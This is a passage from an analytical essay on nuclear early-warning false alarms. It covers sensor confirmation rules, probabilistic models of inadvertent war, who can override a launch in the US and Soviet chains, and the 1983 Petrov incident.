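NORAD's rules apparently also took account of relations with the potential enemy. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (information about whether an enemy was likely to attack). Positive indications from any two of the three justified a "high-confidence assessment". During a crisis, one false alarm from either the satellites or the radars could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

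The calculation suggests that this rule was too lenient. During a crisis, an alarm from one sensor has a 27% probability of being real, compared with 99.7% for an alarm from two independent sensors. Intelligence about a crisis is a good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but it cannot show whether the hot spot on the satellite display is a missile.

A crisis may also raise the number of false alarms. Forces hold more exercises, and crews pay attention to signs they would normally ignore. According to Blair, NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a crisis it would treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. If *f* also rose tenfold, the 88% in the table would fall to 42%. So leaders can be right that war is more likely and still trust an alarm too much.

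### Faults that affect both sensors

The 5% share of common causes was hypothetical, but two of the four serious alarms of 1979–80 began in equipment that handled data from several sensors. In both cases, officers could detect the error because they also had data that bypassed the faulty equipment.

The command posts had less independent confirmation for some types of attack. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four main command posts. The other sensors, including the BMEWS radars, sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. In an attack by land-based missiles, SAC and the Pentagon would have depended on NORAD's computers for confirmation from BMEWS. A fault in those computers could have given every command post the same false radar report, although the satellite data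 would still have contradicted it.

Modern systems combine data more thoroughly. Saltini and colleagues describe a US system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, that combines and analyses raw data to characterise a threat. Combining satellite detections with radar tracks can filter out many false alarms, but it also means that an error in one program can corrupt the evidence from both sensors. If the display shows only the combined result, an officer may not be able to tell whether one or two sensors contributed to it.

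Sensors can also share cables and power supplies. A single telephone switch, for example, caused the 1961 alarm. In September 1985 GAO told Congress that the central command centre would not have an uninterruptible power supply until that November.

Shared assumptions are harder to find because they do not appear on a wiring diagram. The American satellite system identified missiles by comparing their heat with that of Soviet missiles it had observed before. Radar software also needs a description of what an attack looks like. If both descriptions come from the same intelligence estimate, a mistake in that estimate could affect both sensors. If satellite and radar crews depend on the same office to tell them about research rockets, a lost notice will mislead both crews.

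A fault that affects both sensors can produce information that looks unambiguous. Officials have sometimes described the danger too narrowly to include such faults. After the alarms of 1980, according to *Time*, Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that ambiguous computer information had no chance of causing an irretrievable action.

### Deliberate deception

To deceive both sensors physically, an enemy would need something that burned and flew like a missile, which in practice means launching a rocket. An intruder in the computer that combines the sensors' data could create a false alarm without launching anything.

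Falcone and colleagues write that an attacker could hide malicious code in early warning hardware or software before the military installs it, or feed false data into a working system. They expect a nuclear power to use false data mainly to hide its missiles, which would leave the United States less time to respond. They think a weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to use it to show missiles that don't exist, perhaps to start a war between two other countries. Falcone and colleagues also consider an attacker who sends a convincing false signal through several systems at once.

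Deception of this kind undermines the probability calculation. An intruder will seek out the point where the two sensors' data meet, which an accidental fault would affect only by chance. The past rate of accidental faults is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a deliberate one.

An attacker could also cause false alarms just before a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the officers who handled the stray data well in June 1980 could have coped with a real attack that followed it.

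### The costs of waiting for confirmation

In Hart and Goldwater's account of a large Soviet attack, Pave Paws would confirm the satellites' report of submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and BMEWS would confirm their report of land-based missiles several minutes later.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled how much time this would leave for a decision. Their best guesses, which Barrett and colleagues adapted, are below. Barrett and colleagues call acting on one type of sensor "launch on warning" and waiting for both types "launch under attack", but in either case the order would go out before any explosion.

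| Country and attacking missiles | Minutes to decide, one sensor type | Minutes to decide, both types |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 20 | 15 |
| United States, submarine-launched missiles | 3 | 0 |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 16 | 11 |
| Russia, submarine-launched missiles | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for both types of sensor to detect an attack uses about five minutes of the available time if the missiles are land-based, and all of it if they are launched from submarines near the American coast. A government that insists on confirmation in the submarine case has to be prepared to ride out the attack.

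When the radar reports nothing, there are usually no missiles, but the missiles may not have reached its field of view, or it may be broken. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors. Suppose that the radar would report nothing in one real attack in ten. If a satellite reports an attack and the radar does not, the probability that the attack is real falls to 0.04% in peacetime but only to about 4% in a crisis, a risk that few commanders would dismiss.

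Stricter confirmation also increases the number of missed attacks. If the satellites detect 95% of attacks and the radars 90%, independently of each other, a rule that requires both will miss 14.5% of attacks, while one that accepts either will miss 0.5% but let through the false alarms of both. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that missed attacks may make a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed. An enemy who knew how to blind one type of sensor could exploit a rule that required both.

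### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead to nuclear war. Bereanu's early model linked the American and Soviet warning and launch systems, so that one false alarm would automatically set off all four systems. Sennott and Crissey treated every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation would follow if crews could not resolve the alarm in time.

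Barbara Marsh (1985), a US Navy lieutenant, criticised both models in her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. She objected that people made decisions throughout the warning process and that nothing launched automatically. She added that a rise in the number of conferences did not prove that the system was getting worse. NORAD had installed more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. In her own model, accidental war was "not very probable" under what she called launch-under-attack, but significantly more likely under launch-on-warning.

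A year later, Wallace and colleagues estimated that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. Leaders might still decide not to launch after such an alarm.

Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for the United States and Russia. In its main branch, three things must happen: a serious false alarm occurs, officers promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and leaders order a launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of false alarms by the probabilities of the other two steps. Another branch, which contributed little to the total, covers nuclear terrorism that resembles an attack by the other country.

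In a crisis, a lower-level alarm can also lead to a launch if crews do not resolve it in time. With *w* minutes to decide and an average of *y* minutes to resolve an alarm, the chance that it is still unresolved is:

P(unresolved) = e^(−*w*/*y*)

The most likely value of *y* in the model is 3.5 minutes. With 20 minutes to decide, only 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved, but with 3 minutes, 42% would. This is why the distance of submarines from the coast matters so much to the result. If both countries kept theirs far from each other's coasts, the model's median risk would fall from 0.9% a year to 0.3%.

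Barrett and colleagues assumed that a crisis would most likely arise once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges like these.

| Yearly probability of inadvertent war | Mean | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

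The intervals are more informative than the averages, because the averages depend heavily on how the model handles missing data. No leader has ever launched on a false warning, so the model has to guess how likely one would be to do so. It uses a standard statistical formula in which *n* is the number of times leaders have faced such a warning and held back. The average probability of a launch is then:

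1 / (*n* + 2)

For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues counted one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives 33%. For crises they counted none, which gives 50%. These figures mostly reflect how little anyone knows about what leaders would do. If Podvig is right to doubt Yeltsin's story, the rocket may not count. The figure for calm periods would then also rise to 50%, increasing the estimated danger because an alarm was less serious than people had thought.

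The same formula estimates how often officers would promote an alarm to the highest-level conference. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that fewer past false alarms therefore raise the estimated chance of promotion, which offsets part of the benefit of having fewer alarms.

The model also assumes that officers usually call a Threat Assessment Conference when a second sensor confirms an alarm. The cases in Hart and Goldwater's report do not fit this assumption. On 3 October 1979 the false report came from one radar, and on 3 June 1980 no sensor had reported anything. The model therefore treats some unconfirmed alarms as confirmed.

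Barrett and colleagues list other weaknesses in their model. Their alarm rates date from 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has not released newer figures. They treat Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones, which would overstate the risk if Russia still waits for explosions before launching. They also warn that the model may understate the total risk because it leaves out many possible failure modes. The period without nuclear war is too short to show whether their estimate is too high or too low.

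Other estimates also include deliberate war. Martin Hellman, an engineer, put the yearly chance that deterrence would fail for any reason at about 1%. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, found an expected probability of nuclear war above 50% over 66 years, which is also about 1% a year if the risk was constant. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman writes that risk analysis can reveal overlooked paths to nuclear war but that there are "significant challenges" in transferring it from engineering to deterrence. His figure is similar to the median of Barrett and colleagues, but they took their estimate of how often crises occur from him, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be between independent estimates.

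## What each person in the warning chain can and cannot override

Every estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war includes guesses about how people would respond to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues had almost no evidence for the most important guess, the chance that a leader would launch. Official documents and former officers' accounts provide more evidence about what each person in the warning chain knows, may decide and can undo.

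### What "human control" can mean

An override is a person's power to reject, stop or reverse what a system reports or does. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system takes the step unless a person stops it, so the step goes ahead if that person hesitates.

Both terms describe a single step, so a system can have a human in the loop at one step and nobody at another. In November 1979, NORAD's system automatically sent a false warning to other command centres, but only the president could have ordered a launch in response.

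Meaningful human control is a stricter idea, usually implying that the person has enough information, time and authority to decide differently from the machine. Somebody who must approve a machine's recommendation within ten seconds is in the loop but has little meaningful control. Governments have not agreed on a definition. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that each country has its own understanding of human control, and that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human control.

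Diplomats have discussed human control in most detail for conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report on those talks, cited by Su and colleagues, a human operator should be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks, targets, area and duration, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. A president has most of these abilities before ordering a missile launch, but nobody can interrupt the missile after it has launched.

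In nuclear warning, "human control" can refer to any of three powers:

- doubting a report, by judging that a warning is false or unproven
- withholding a launch order, whatever the report shows
- stopping a launch after somebody has ordered it

A satellite operator can doubt an alarm but cannot countermand a launch order, while a president can refuse to launch but cannot personally check the satellite's data. A government that promises only that a human will decide whether to launch could still automate the reports that person relies on.

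### The time each person has

The timetable for an American launch on warning in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) begins when Russia fires land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later interviewed many senior nuclear commanders.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust and send data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
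| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and call any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre briefs the president on the threat and the strike options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
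| 18–20 | The command centre sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |

The president hears the strike options before the radars have confirmed anything. If confirmation comes at minute 15, two minutes remain to use it. An attack from submarines would shorten every step.

The next table shows how these times apply to the American roles. It also includes the crew of the Soviet reserve command post. The times for the conference and the president apply if the president wants to launch before the missiles land.

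| Person | Information independent of the alarm | Authority and discretion | Minutes | If wrong | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console operator | Raw sensor data and equipment checks | Rates the warning and may call it false | About 3 | A false alarm goes higher, or leaders lose time in a real attack | The rating, by a later report |
| Warning-centre commander | Other sensors and intelligence | Gives the official assessment and decides how urgently to involve leaders | Up to 5 | The president considers retaliating for nothing, or hears of an attack too late | The assessment and most alert measures |
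| Assessment conference | Data from several command posts, and members' political knowledge | Questions the evidence and advises, but has no veto | Up to 13 | The president acts on bad advice | The advice, until the president gives an order |
| President | Political knowledge and whatever advisers can add | Launches, waits or does nothing, without needing consent | About 7 | The country starts a nuclear war, or loses missiles and perhaps its leaders | The order, until missiles leave; bombers can turn back later |
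| Launch crew | Almost none | Checks the order's codes and must carry out a valid order | About 2 | The crew fires by mistake, or fails to retaliate | Nothing once the missile has left |
| Soviet reserve post | Evidence of nuclear explosions, and the state of its links to leaders | May order a launch under set conditions; its freedom to refuse is unknown | Unknown | As for the president | Nothing once the missiles have left |

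### Warning crews and their commanders

Operators cannot always stop a false alarm from leaving their site. Some Soviet alarms apparently went up the whole chain before anyone had judged them, including the one that duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported as false in September 1983. In such cases, commanders learn of an operator's doubts only after they receive the alarm.

Operators have no authority over weapons, but they can still prevent a mistaken launch by reporting no confidence in a warning, because officials notify the president only at medium or high confidence. The same team could also dismiss a real attack, and correcting that error later would use up minutes that the president needed.

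How a warning reaches the president depends on the size of the apparent attack. For *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) interviewed General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which took over SAC's nuclear role in 1992. Kehler said that officers normally still bring in more senior people step by step, as in the Cold War conferences, and involve the president only if necessary. But in a massive surprise attack, he said, STRATCOM's commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre would probably bring in the president immediately.

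The Soviet system may have had a similar shortcut. Podvig thinks an alarm labelled "a massive launch" may have gone to the General Staff automatically, before the lower command centres had evaluated it. This saves time in a real massive attack, when there is the least to spare, but the most frightening false alarms may then get the fewest checks on their way up. In November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles, the kind of alarm that such a shortcut would send up before evaluation.

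### The conference

American officials distinguish two kinds of conference with the president. In an emergency conference, advisers discuss what is happening and how to respond. According to Knight-Boyle, a formal decision conference begins once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes. The start of a decision conference does not mean that anyone has established whether the attack is real.

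Members of either conference can challenge the evidence, but none can block an order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in a 2021 memorandum that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but outside the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service. He would help authenticate the president's order and make sure that the president was "fully informed".

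The defence secretary has no formal part in authorising a launch either. Under US law, the military chain of command runs through the secretary unless the president directs otherwise. Blair presumes this exception explains why the launch procedure skips the secretary.

The people who brief the president have no veto, but they have great influence. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that concentrating launch power in one person also empowers that person's main source of information. In Blair's timetable, a single officer describes the threat, explains the options and recommends one in about a minute. That summary may leave out the warning team's doubts. "Medium confidence" could mean that two sensors disagree or that only one has reported so far, and a president who does not know which will find it hard to judge whether waiting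 would help.

### The president's power to wait

A president can always refuse to launch, or wait to see whether anything lands. A military aide carries the prepared strike options in a "black book", which planners simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too complicated for a quick decision. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president may also reject all the prepared options and ask STRATCOM to plan a different one.

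Blair doubted that a president would feel free to wait, because he thought the plans and drills would push the president towards a prepared strike. *A Sobering Duty*, another CSIS study, gives some reason for optimism, because most presidents were horrified by the plans they were shown, consulted their advisers and tried to avoid using nuclear weapons. But no president it covers had to decide with warheads apparently minutes away, so it does not settle whether a president would feel free to wait.

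How much a president risks by waiting depends largely on whether weapons and the command network would survive an attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that missiles on submarines might survive and that bombers could leave their bases earlier in a crisis, so a president could wait. Blair replied that surviving submarines are useful only if an order reaches them. He expected the command network to collapse within minutes, or at most hours, of a nuclear attack.

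Blair's figure is hard to check. Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, argued in 1987 that any estimate of whether orders would get through relied on too many assumptions to be useful. A president deciding whether to wait would therefore have no reliable estimate of the risk.

Stopping a launch after ordering it is much harder than withholding the order, and once the weapons are launched, only the bombers can turn back. US doctrine does provide for cancelling a launch order. Shanahan lists "termination" among the decisions that the command system must be able to carry out. If the president learns at minute 19 that the alarm was false and the crews are ready to fire at minute 22, a cancellation has three minutes to reach all of them, or longer if the order specifies a later launch time.

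### The argument over sole authority

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. In India, by contrast, only a political council can authorise a launch, and Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary did not have sole authority to order one.

Presidential control of American nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint on the military. The secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Japan, and Knight-Boyle finds strong evidence that President Truman was not involved in issuing it. Truman ordered the atomic bombings to stop in August, after the second one. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948. Soviet missiles later gave it a second justification, because a president might have only minutes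 to respond.

The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. A false alarm belongs to the first group, where the case for the president's sole authority is strongest. If a second official had to agree, an attack might kill that person or cut them off before they could respond. A CSIS brief describes the concern that limits on that authority could delay a response, weaken deterrence and reduce allies' confidence in American protection. Some analysts add that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and that the president can always choose to wait.

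Supporters also point to practical limits on what a president can do. *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021), from CNAS, another Washington research institute, rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they wish. Military lawyers check the prepared options against the law of armed conflict, and officers only have to obey legal orders. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. If a false alarm is convincing, retaliation may look legal to everyone involved.

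Opponents of sole authority object that the system has no protection against an impulsive or incapacitated president. Blair thought such a president could probably get a strike carried out, especially a prepared one against a recognised adversary such as Russia. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card that held his codes, and the FBI recovered the card from a bin. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority.

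Officials have not always followed the formal rule. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, senior officials put US forces on a higher nuclear alert while President Nixon slept. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had already told the Pentagon to contact him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from Nixon. Critics can cite this as evidence that even Nixon's own officials distrusted the system, but it also shows that an informal check can leave nobody sure who is in command.

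Several bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. They are aimed mainly at presidents who order a strike without any warning of an attack. They would probably do little about a false alarm, because a president who believes one thinks the enemy has fired first.

A rule requiring a second official to approve retaliation would also apply to false alarms, but its value depends on how independently that official judges the evidence. Suppose the president and the second official each have a 20% chance of approving retaliation for a convincing false alarm. If they judge independently, the chance that both approve is 4%. If they hear the same briefing, and the second official agrees with a mistaken president three times out of four, the chance is 15%. The rule could also prevent retaliation in a real attack, because both officials must be reachable. If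 each is independently reachable 90% of the time, the chance of reaching both is 81%.

A second official would therefore help most if they had their own source of information, such as a direct line to a warning centre. Without one, a second official would be a better safeguard against a reckless president than against a false alarm.

### What a launch crew can know

Blair was on duty in an underground launch centre in Montana during the alert of October 1973. Around midnight, a message from the Pentagon ordered him and his crewmate to prepare their missiles. Unaware that Nixon was asleep, they took out their launch keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited for the order to fire.

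The crew checks the codes in a launch order against its own. A match shows only that the sender had the right codes, not that the president approved the order or that an attack is under way. The president's card proves only the president's identity, while the military holds the codes that authorise a launch. Blair wrote that a crew would not know whether an order came from the president or from an unauthorised source.

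Training does not encourage missile crews to question a launch order. According to Blair, a typical missile officer practised launching hundreds of times and signed a statement of unreserved willingness to carry out a real launch.

A STRATCOM instruction from June 2020, SI 526-01, defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". This covers the period from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon. Where feasible, flight tests begin with a practice order so that they cover the whole sequence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the copy of the instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

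This measures execution, so a crew that promptly carried out a correctly coded order based on a false alarm would count as a success, and a crew that hesitated because the order seemed absurd would count as a failure. The definition also leaves out how often crews reject invalid orders. A good score is therefore no evidence that they do, though the military may test this elsewhere.

Hayes mainly worries that the measure makes commanders overconfident. STRATCOM does not include crew performance when it calculates the probability that a weapon will reach its target. In his example, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out an order 85% of the time, so the combined probability is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%.

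The same 85% is a danger when the order is mistaken. If ten crews receive the order and each independently has a 15% chance of failing to act, the chance that none of them acts is 0.15^10, or about six in a billion. Preventing a mistaken launch at this stage would require every crew to fail to act, so the safeguards need to work earlier.

### The Soviet alert order that one command centre obeyed

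A Soviet case from the mid-1970s shows that officers sometimes reject a mistaken order. A technical malfunction automatically generated an order to go on combat alert and sent it to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the country's land-based missiles. The order apparently reached about thirty command centres, including the central command post and those of the missile armies and divisions. Only one, at a division, put its unit on alert. The others recognised the mistake and departed from standard procedure.

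Podvig takes the case from Valery Yarynich's book and does not explain how the officers recognised the error. Yarynich called this order a "preliminary command", but Podvig cautions that it only raised the alert level and was not the preliminary command that opens the channels for a launch order.

The case is encouraging about human judgement, but it is limited evidence. The people who ignored the order worked in command centres and probably knew more about the wider situation than a launch bunker crew would. They may also have telephoned one another, in which case there were far fewer than thirty independent judgements. Ignoring an alert order is also easier than ignoring a launch order during an apparent attack.

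The one centre that mistakenly obeyed did little harm because an alert can be reversed. If the order had been to launch, and the missiles had been able to respond, that one centre could have been enough to start a war. The Soviet safeguard against this was to require a genuine preliminary command first.

Soviet designers also set a numerical standard for unauthorised launches, which were to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Neither this standard nor STRATCOM's measure of crews covers a launch that leaders properly authorise because they believe a false alarm.

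### The reserve command post and Perimeter

A false alarm alone could not allow the crew of the Soviet reserve command post to use Perimeter's command missiles. The crew needed the preliminary command, confirmation of nuclear explosions, and proof that both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

The loss of the leadership would be the hardest condition to establish, because a crew might have to infer it from silence. In 1961, SAC officers mistook silence on their lines for a sign of attack. The worst case would be an accidental nuclear explosion and a communications failure after leaders had sent the preliminary command. The leaders, still alive, might recognise the explosion as an accident, but the crew would have to judge it without them.

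Several facts that would show how much the crew could override remain unknown:

- Podvig does not know how much autonomy the crew had in starting a retaliatory strike. It may have been free to hold back after the conditions were met, or its instructions may have required it to launch.
- No public account establishes how the crew was to tell dead leaders from broken communications, or how long it had to wait before deciding.
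- Russia may have changed the procedure since the Soviet period.

Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode that would have removed the crew's judgement, but by Podvig's account it was never used. The idea was to switch it on during a "threatening period" and tell the adversary it was on, presumably to deter an attack on the leadership.

The United States also had a way to launch without its leaders. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, although Kennedy only left Eisenhower's instructions in force. The commanders, who included the general aboard SAC's airborne command post, Looking Glass, could act if an identified enemy had carried out confirmed nuclear strikes and the leadership was incapacitated or out of contact. Blair reports that President Clinton and Defense Secretary William Perry withdrew this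 authority around 1993, and that Perry confirmed this to him.

Delegation of launch authority could come up again in a crisis. Blair expected that if a president chose to ride out an attack, advisers would almost certainly ask whether to delegate that authority first. A president who waited because the alarm might be false could then have to decide which officers would be allowed to launch if the attack was real.

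## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and many people have since credited him with preventing a nuclear war. The system's threat model had a gap, and a human overrode its warning. However, the designers had foreseen more than the usual story suggests, and Petrov may have done less to prevent a war.

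### How the satellites looked for missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko ("Eye"), which the Soviet military had accepted for service in December 1982. American warning satellites looked down at the Earth's surface. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Oko satellites instead looked at the Earth's edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against the black of space.

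This view required an unusual orbit. According to Podvig's 2002 history, each satellite circled the Earth twice a day at altitudes between about 600 km and 39,700 km. A satellite could detect a missile against space only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the American missile fields. Each could therefore watch for launches for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four satellites. The full design had nine, and seven were working in September 1983.

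The Soviet Union chose this view partly because its sensors could not yet pick out a missile against the Earth's surface. Cost also mattered, because the early satellites lasted only about two years and launching them into geostationary orbit, where they would stay above one point on the equator, was more expensive.

The designers also had to deal with sunlight, because an infrared sensor can mistake a bright reflection from clouds or snow for a missile's exhaust. They had two defences:

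- **The viewing angle.** Light travelling from the Earth's surface to a satellite near the horizon crosses a lot of air, which absorbs much of the infrared. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write that the Soviet designers chose the angle to increase this absorption.
- **Several satellites at once.** Podvig's history explains that the nine orbits let more than one satellite watch the missile fields at the same time. Direct sunlight or reflections from clouds were then less likely to blind all of them. He considers this a more important reason for the arrangement than protection against breakdowns.

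The designers had therefore chosen the geometry partly to avoid reflected sunlight. But their second defence, an extra satellite, dealt mainly with blinding, which leads to missed attacks. An extra satellite prevents a false alarm only if the computer waits for it to confirm the first one's report.

### Why the defence failed

On the night of the alarm, a few days after the autumn equinox, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, monitoring the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. According to a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite were aligned so that high clouds could reflect sunlight straight into the sensor.

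High clouds weakened the first defence because they lie above most of the air. If the atmosphere absorbed half the infrared in a vertical beam, for example, only about 4% of the infrared leaving the ground at 12 degrees above the horizon would get through, because it would cross almost five times as much air. From a cloud above three-quarters of the air, about 43% would get through at the same angle.

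The clouds may also have reflected sunlight like mirrors. A cloud usually scatters sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Forden and colleagues suggest that in the alignment they describe, the clouds could have sent a concentrated beam towards the satellite, and the computer would have counted new launches as different clouds caught the light. They present this as a guess because they only infer that there were high clouds over Montana.

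A high-level commission investigated the false alarm for the defence minister and reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. This finding is compatible with the reconstruction, since it explains why the computer failed to reject the light, while the reconstruction explains how the light reached the sensor.

The designers thus seem to have anticipated reflected sunlight but misjudged how it would look. They expected the atmosphere to dim it, and the software could not cope when it stayed bright. Forden, however, thinks it is hard to know whether the effect was a complete surprise. He suggests that the alignment may have occurred for the first time since the system became operational.

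Years of trials had given the designers little experience of sunlight over the operational missile bases, so they had little chance to discover the problem. Until early 1981 the satellites flew in orbits shifted about 30 degrees to the west, from which they could not detect launches from those bases. Podvig thinks the satellites were probably watching American test launches from Vandenberg in California.

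In 1984 the Soviet Union put an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, which let it watch the missile fields from two very different angles. Forden and colleagues connect this with the false alarm, and Forden says the new satellites were apparently meant to provide the second angle. Podvig's history makes the connection less certain, because the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981 and originally planned to start using it in 1982. The alarm may still have made the satellite more urgent. Sunlight could also blind the new satellite, though rarely at the same moment as the others. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out reflected sunlight.

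### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer. According to the British research institute Chatham House, he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

The computer first reported one launch. Within minutes it had reported five, and the alarm became a warning of a "missile attack". The console also displayed a 3, which meant that the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The rating made Petrov suspicious because he thought the system was technically incapable of such certainty.

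The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but these checks did not rule out an unforeseen input such as the reflected sunlight.

Operators could also check wide-view infrared and visible-light pictures from smaller telescopes on the satellites. Podvig reports that these did not confirm a launch. Chatham House instead says that poor weather prevented a visual check. The difference matters because a picture with no missile in it would have been evidence against an attack only if the view had been clear.

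Petrov gave conflicting accounts of how he reached his decision. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Moscow research institute, notes that in some interviews he said he was forbidden to use the visual operators' information, while in others he said their lack of confirmation helped him decide.

Chatham House adds that Petrov checked data from other satellites, which matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's position. Several satellites may have caught reflections, or the readings he compared may not have been independent.

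Petrov then reported to the early-warning army's command centre that the alarm was false. Shipler (2022) describes him spending five minutes with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, but Petrov said in an interview quoted by the PIR Center that he called after two minutes. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50–50. If he was that unsure, his report sounded more certain than he was, though his superiors could still check the report against the radars.

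### Would his reasons have worked on another night?

The reasons Petrov gave for rejecting the alarm came from sensors, his knowledge of the system, and his beliefs about how a war would start. The table shows how each reason would apply to a real attack by five missiles and to a false alarm from a more mature system.

| Reason | Basis | Real attack by five missiles | False alarm from a mature system |
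|---|---|---|---|
| No missile in the pictures | Sensor evidence | Reliable only if the view was clear | Still useful if the view was clear |
| Nothing on radar | Sensor evidence | Misleading in the first minutes | No help in the first minutes, but strong evidence later |
| New system with known false alarms | Knowledge of the system | Misleading | Largely gone |
| Reliability rating too high to believe | Knowledge of the system | Misleading | Gone, and the rating would encourage belief |
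| Too few missiles, all from one base | Belief about war | Misleading | Still useful, unless the display showed hundreds |
| Surprise attack unlikely | Belief about war | Misleading | Still useful in calm periods |

Petrov decided too early for the lack of radar detections to be much evidence of a false alarm. Forden and colleagues estimate that satellites might give Soviet leaders 30 minutes' warning and radars 15, so even in a real attack, the radars would have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes.

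Petrov's distrust of the system had a better basis, since he knew it had produced false alarms before. The satellites' best-documented faults were less relevant, because they made the system more likely to miss an attack than to report a false one. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a self-destruct charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed them in 1983.

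Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was the number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later. Forden notes that Petrov's superiors had repeatedly told him to expect a massive strike, so this belief came partly from his training. The computer treated five launches as a more serious threat than one, but Petrov compared them with the hundreds he expected and found them less believable.

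This reason depended on how many clouds happened to reflect sunlight. In an earlier illustration, a single-sensor alarm during a crisis had a 27% chance of being real. Suppose that 1% of real attacks and half of all false alarms caused by sunlight would appear as about five missiles. The chance that Petrov's alarm was real then falls to about 0.7%.

Suppose the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. If 90% of real attacks look like that, but only 1% of false alarms caused by sunlight do, the chance of a real attack rises to about 97%. These inputs are invented, but they show how the same officer, reasoning the same way, could have reached the opposite conclusion if the pattern of clouds had been different.

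His belief that a surprise attack was unlikely was also open to dispute. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, in which he made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective. By 1983 Andropov led the country. Other documents in the collection show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. An officer who shared those fears could have seen the same display and found the alarm more credible.

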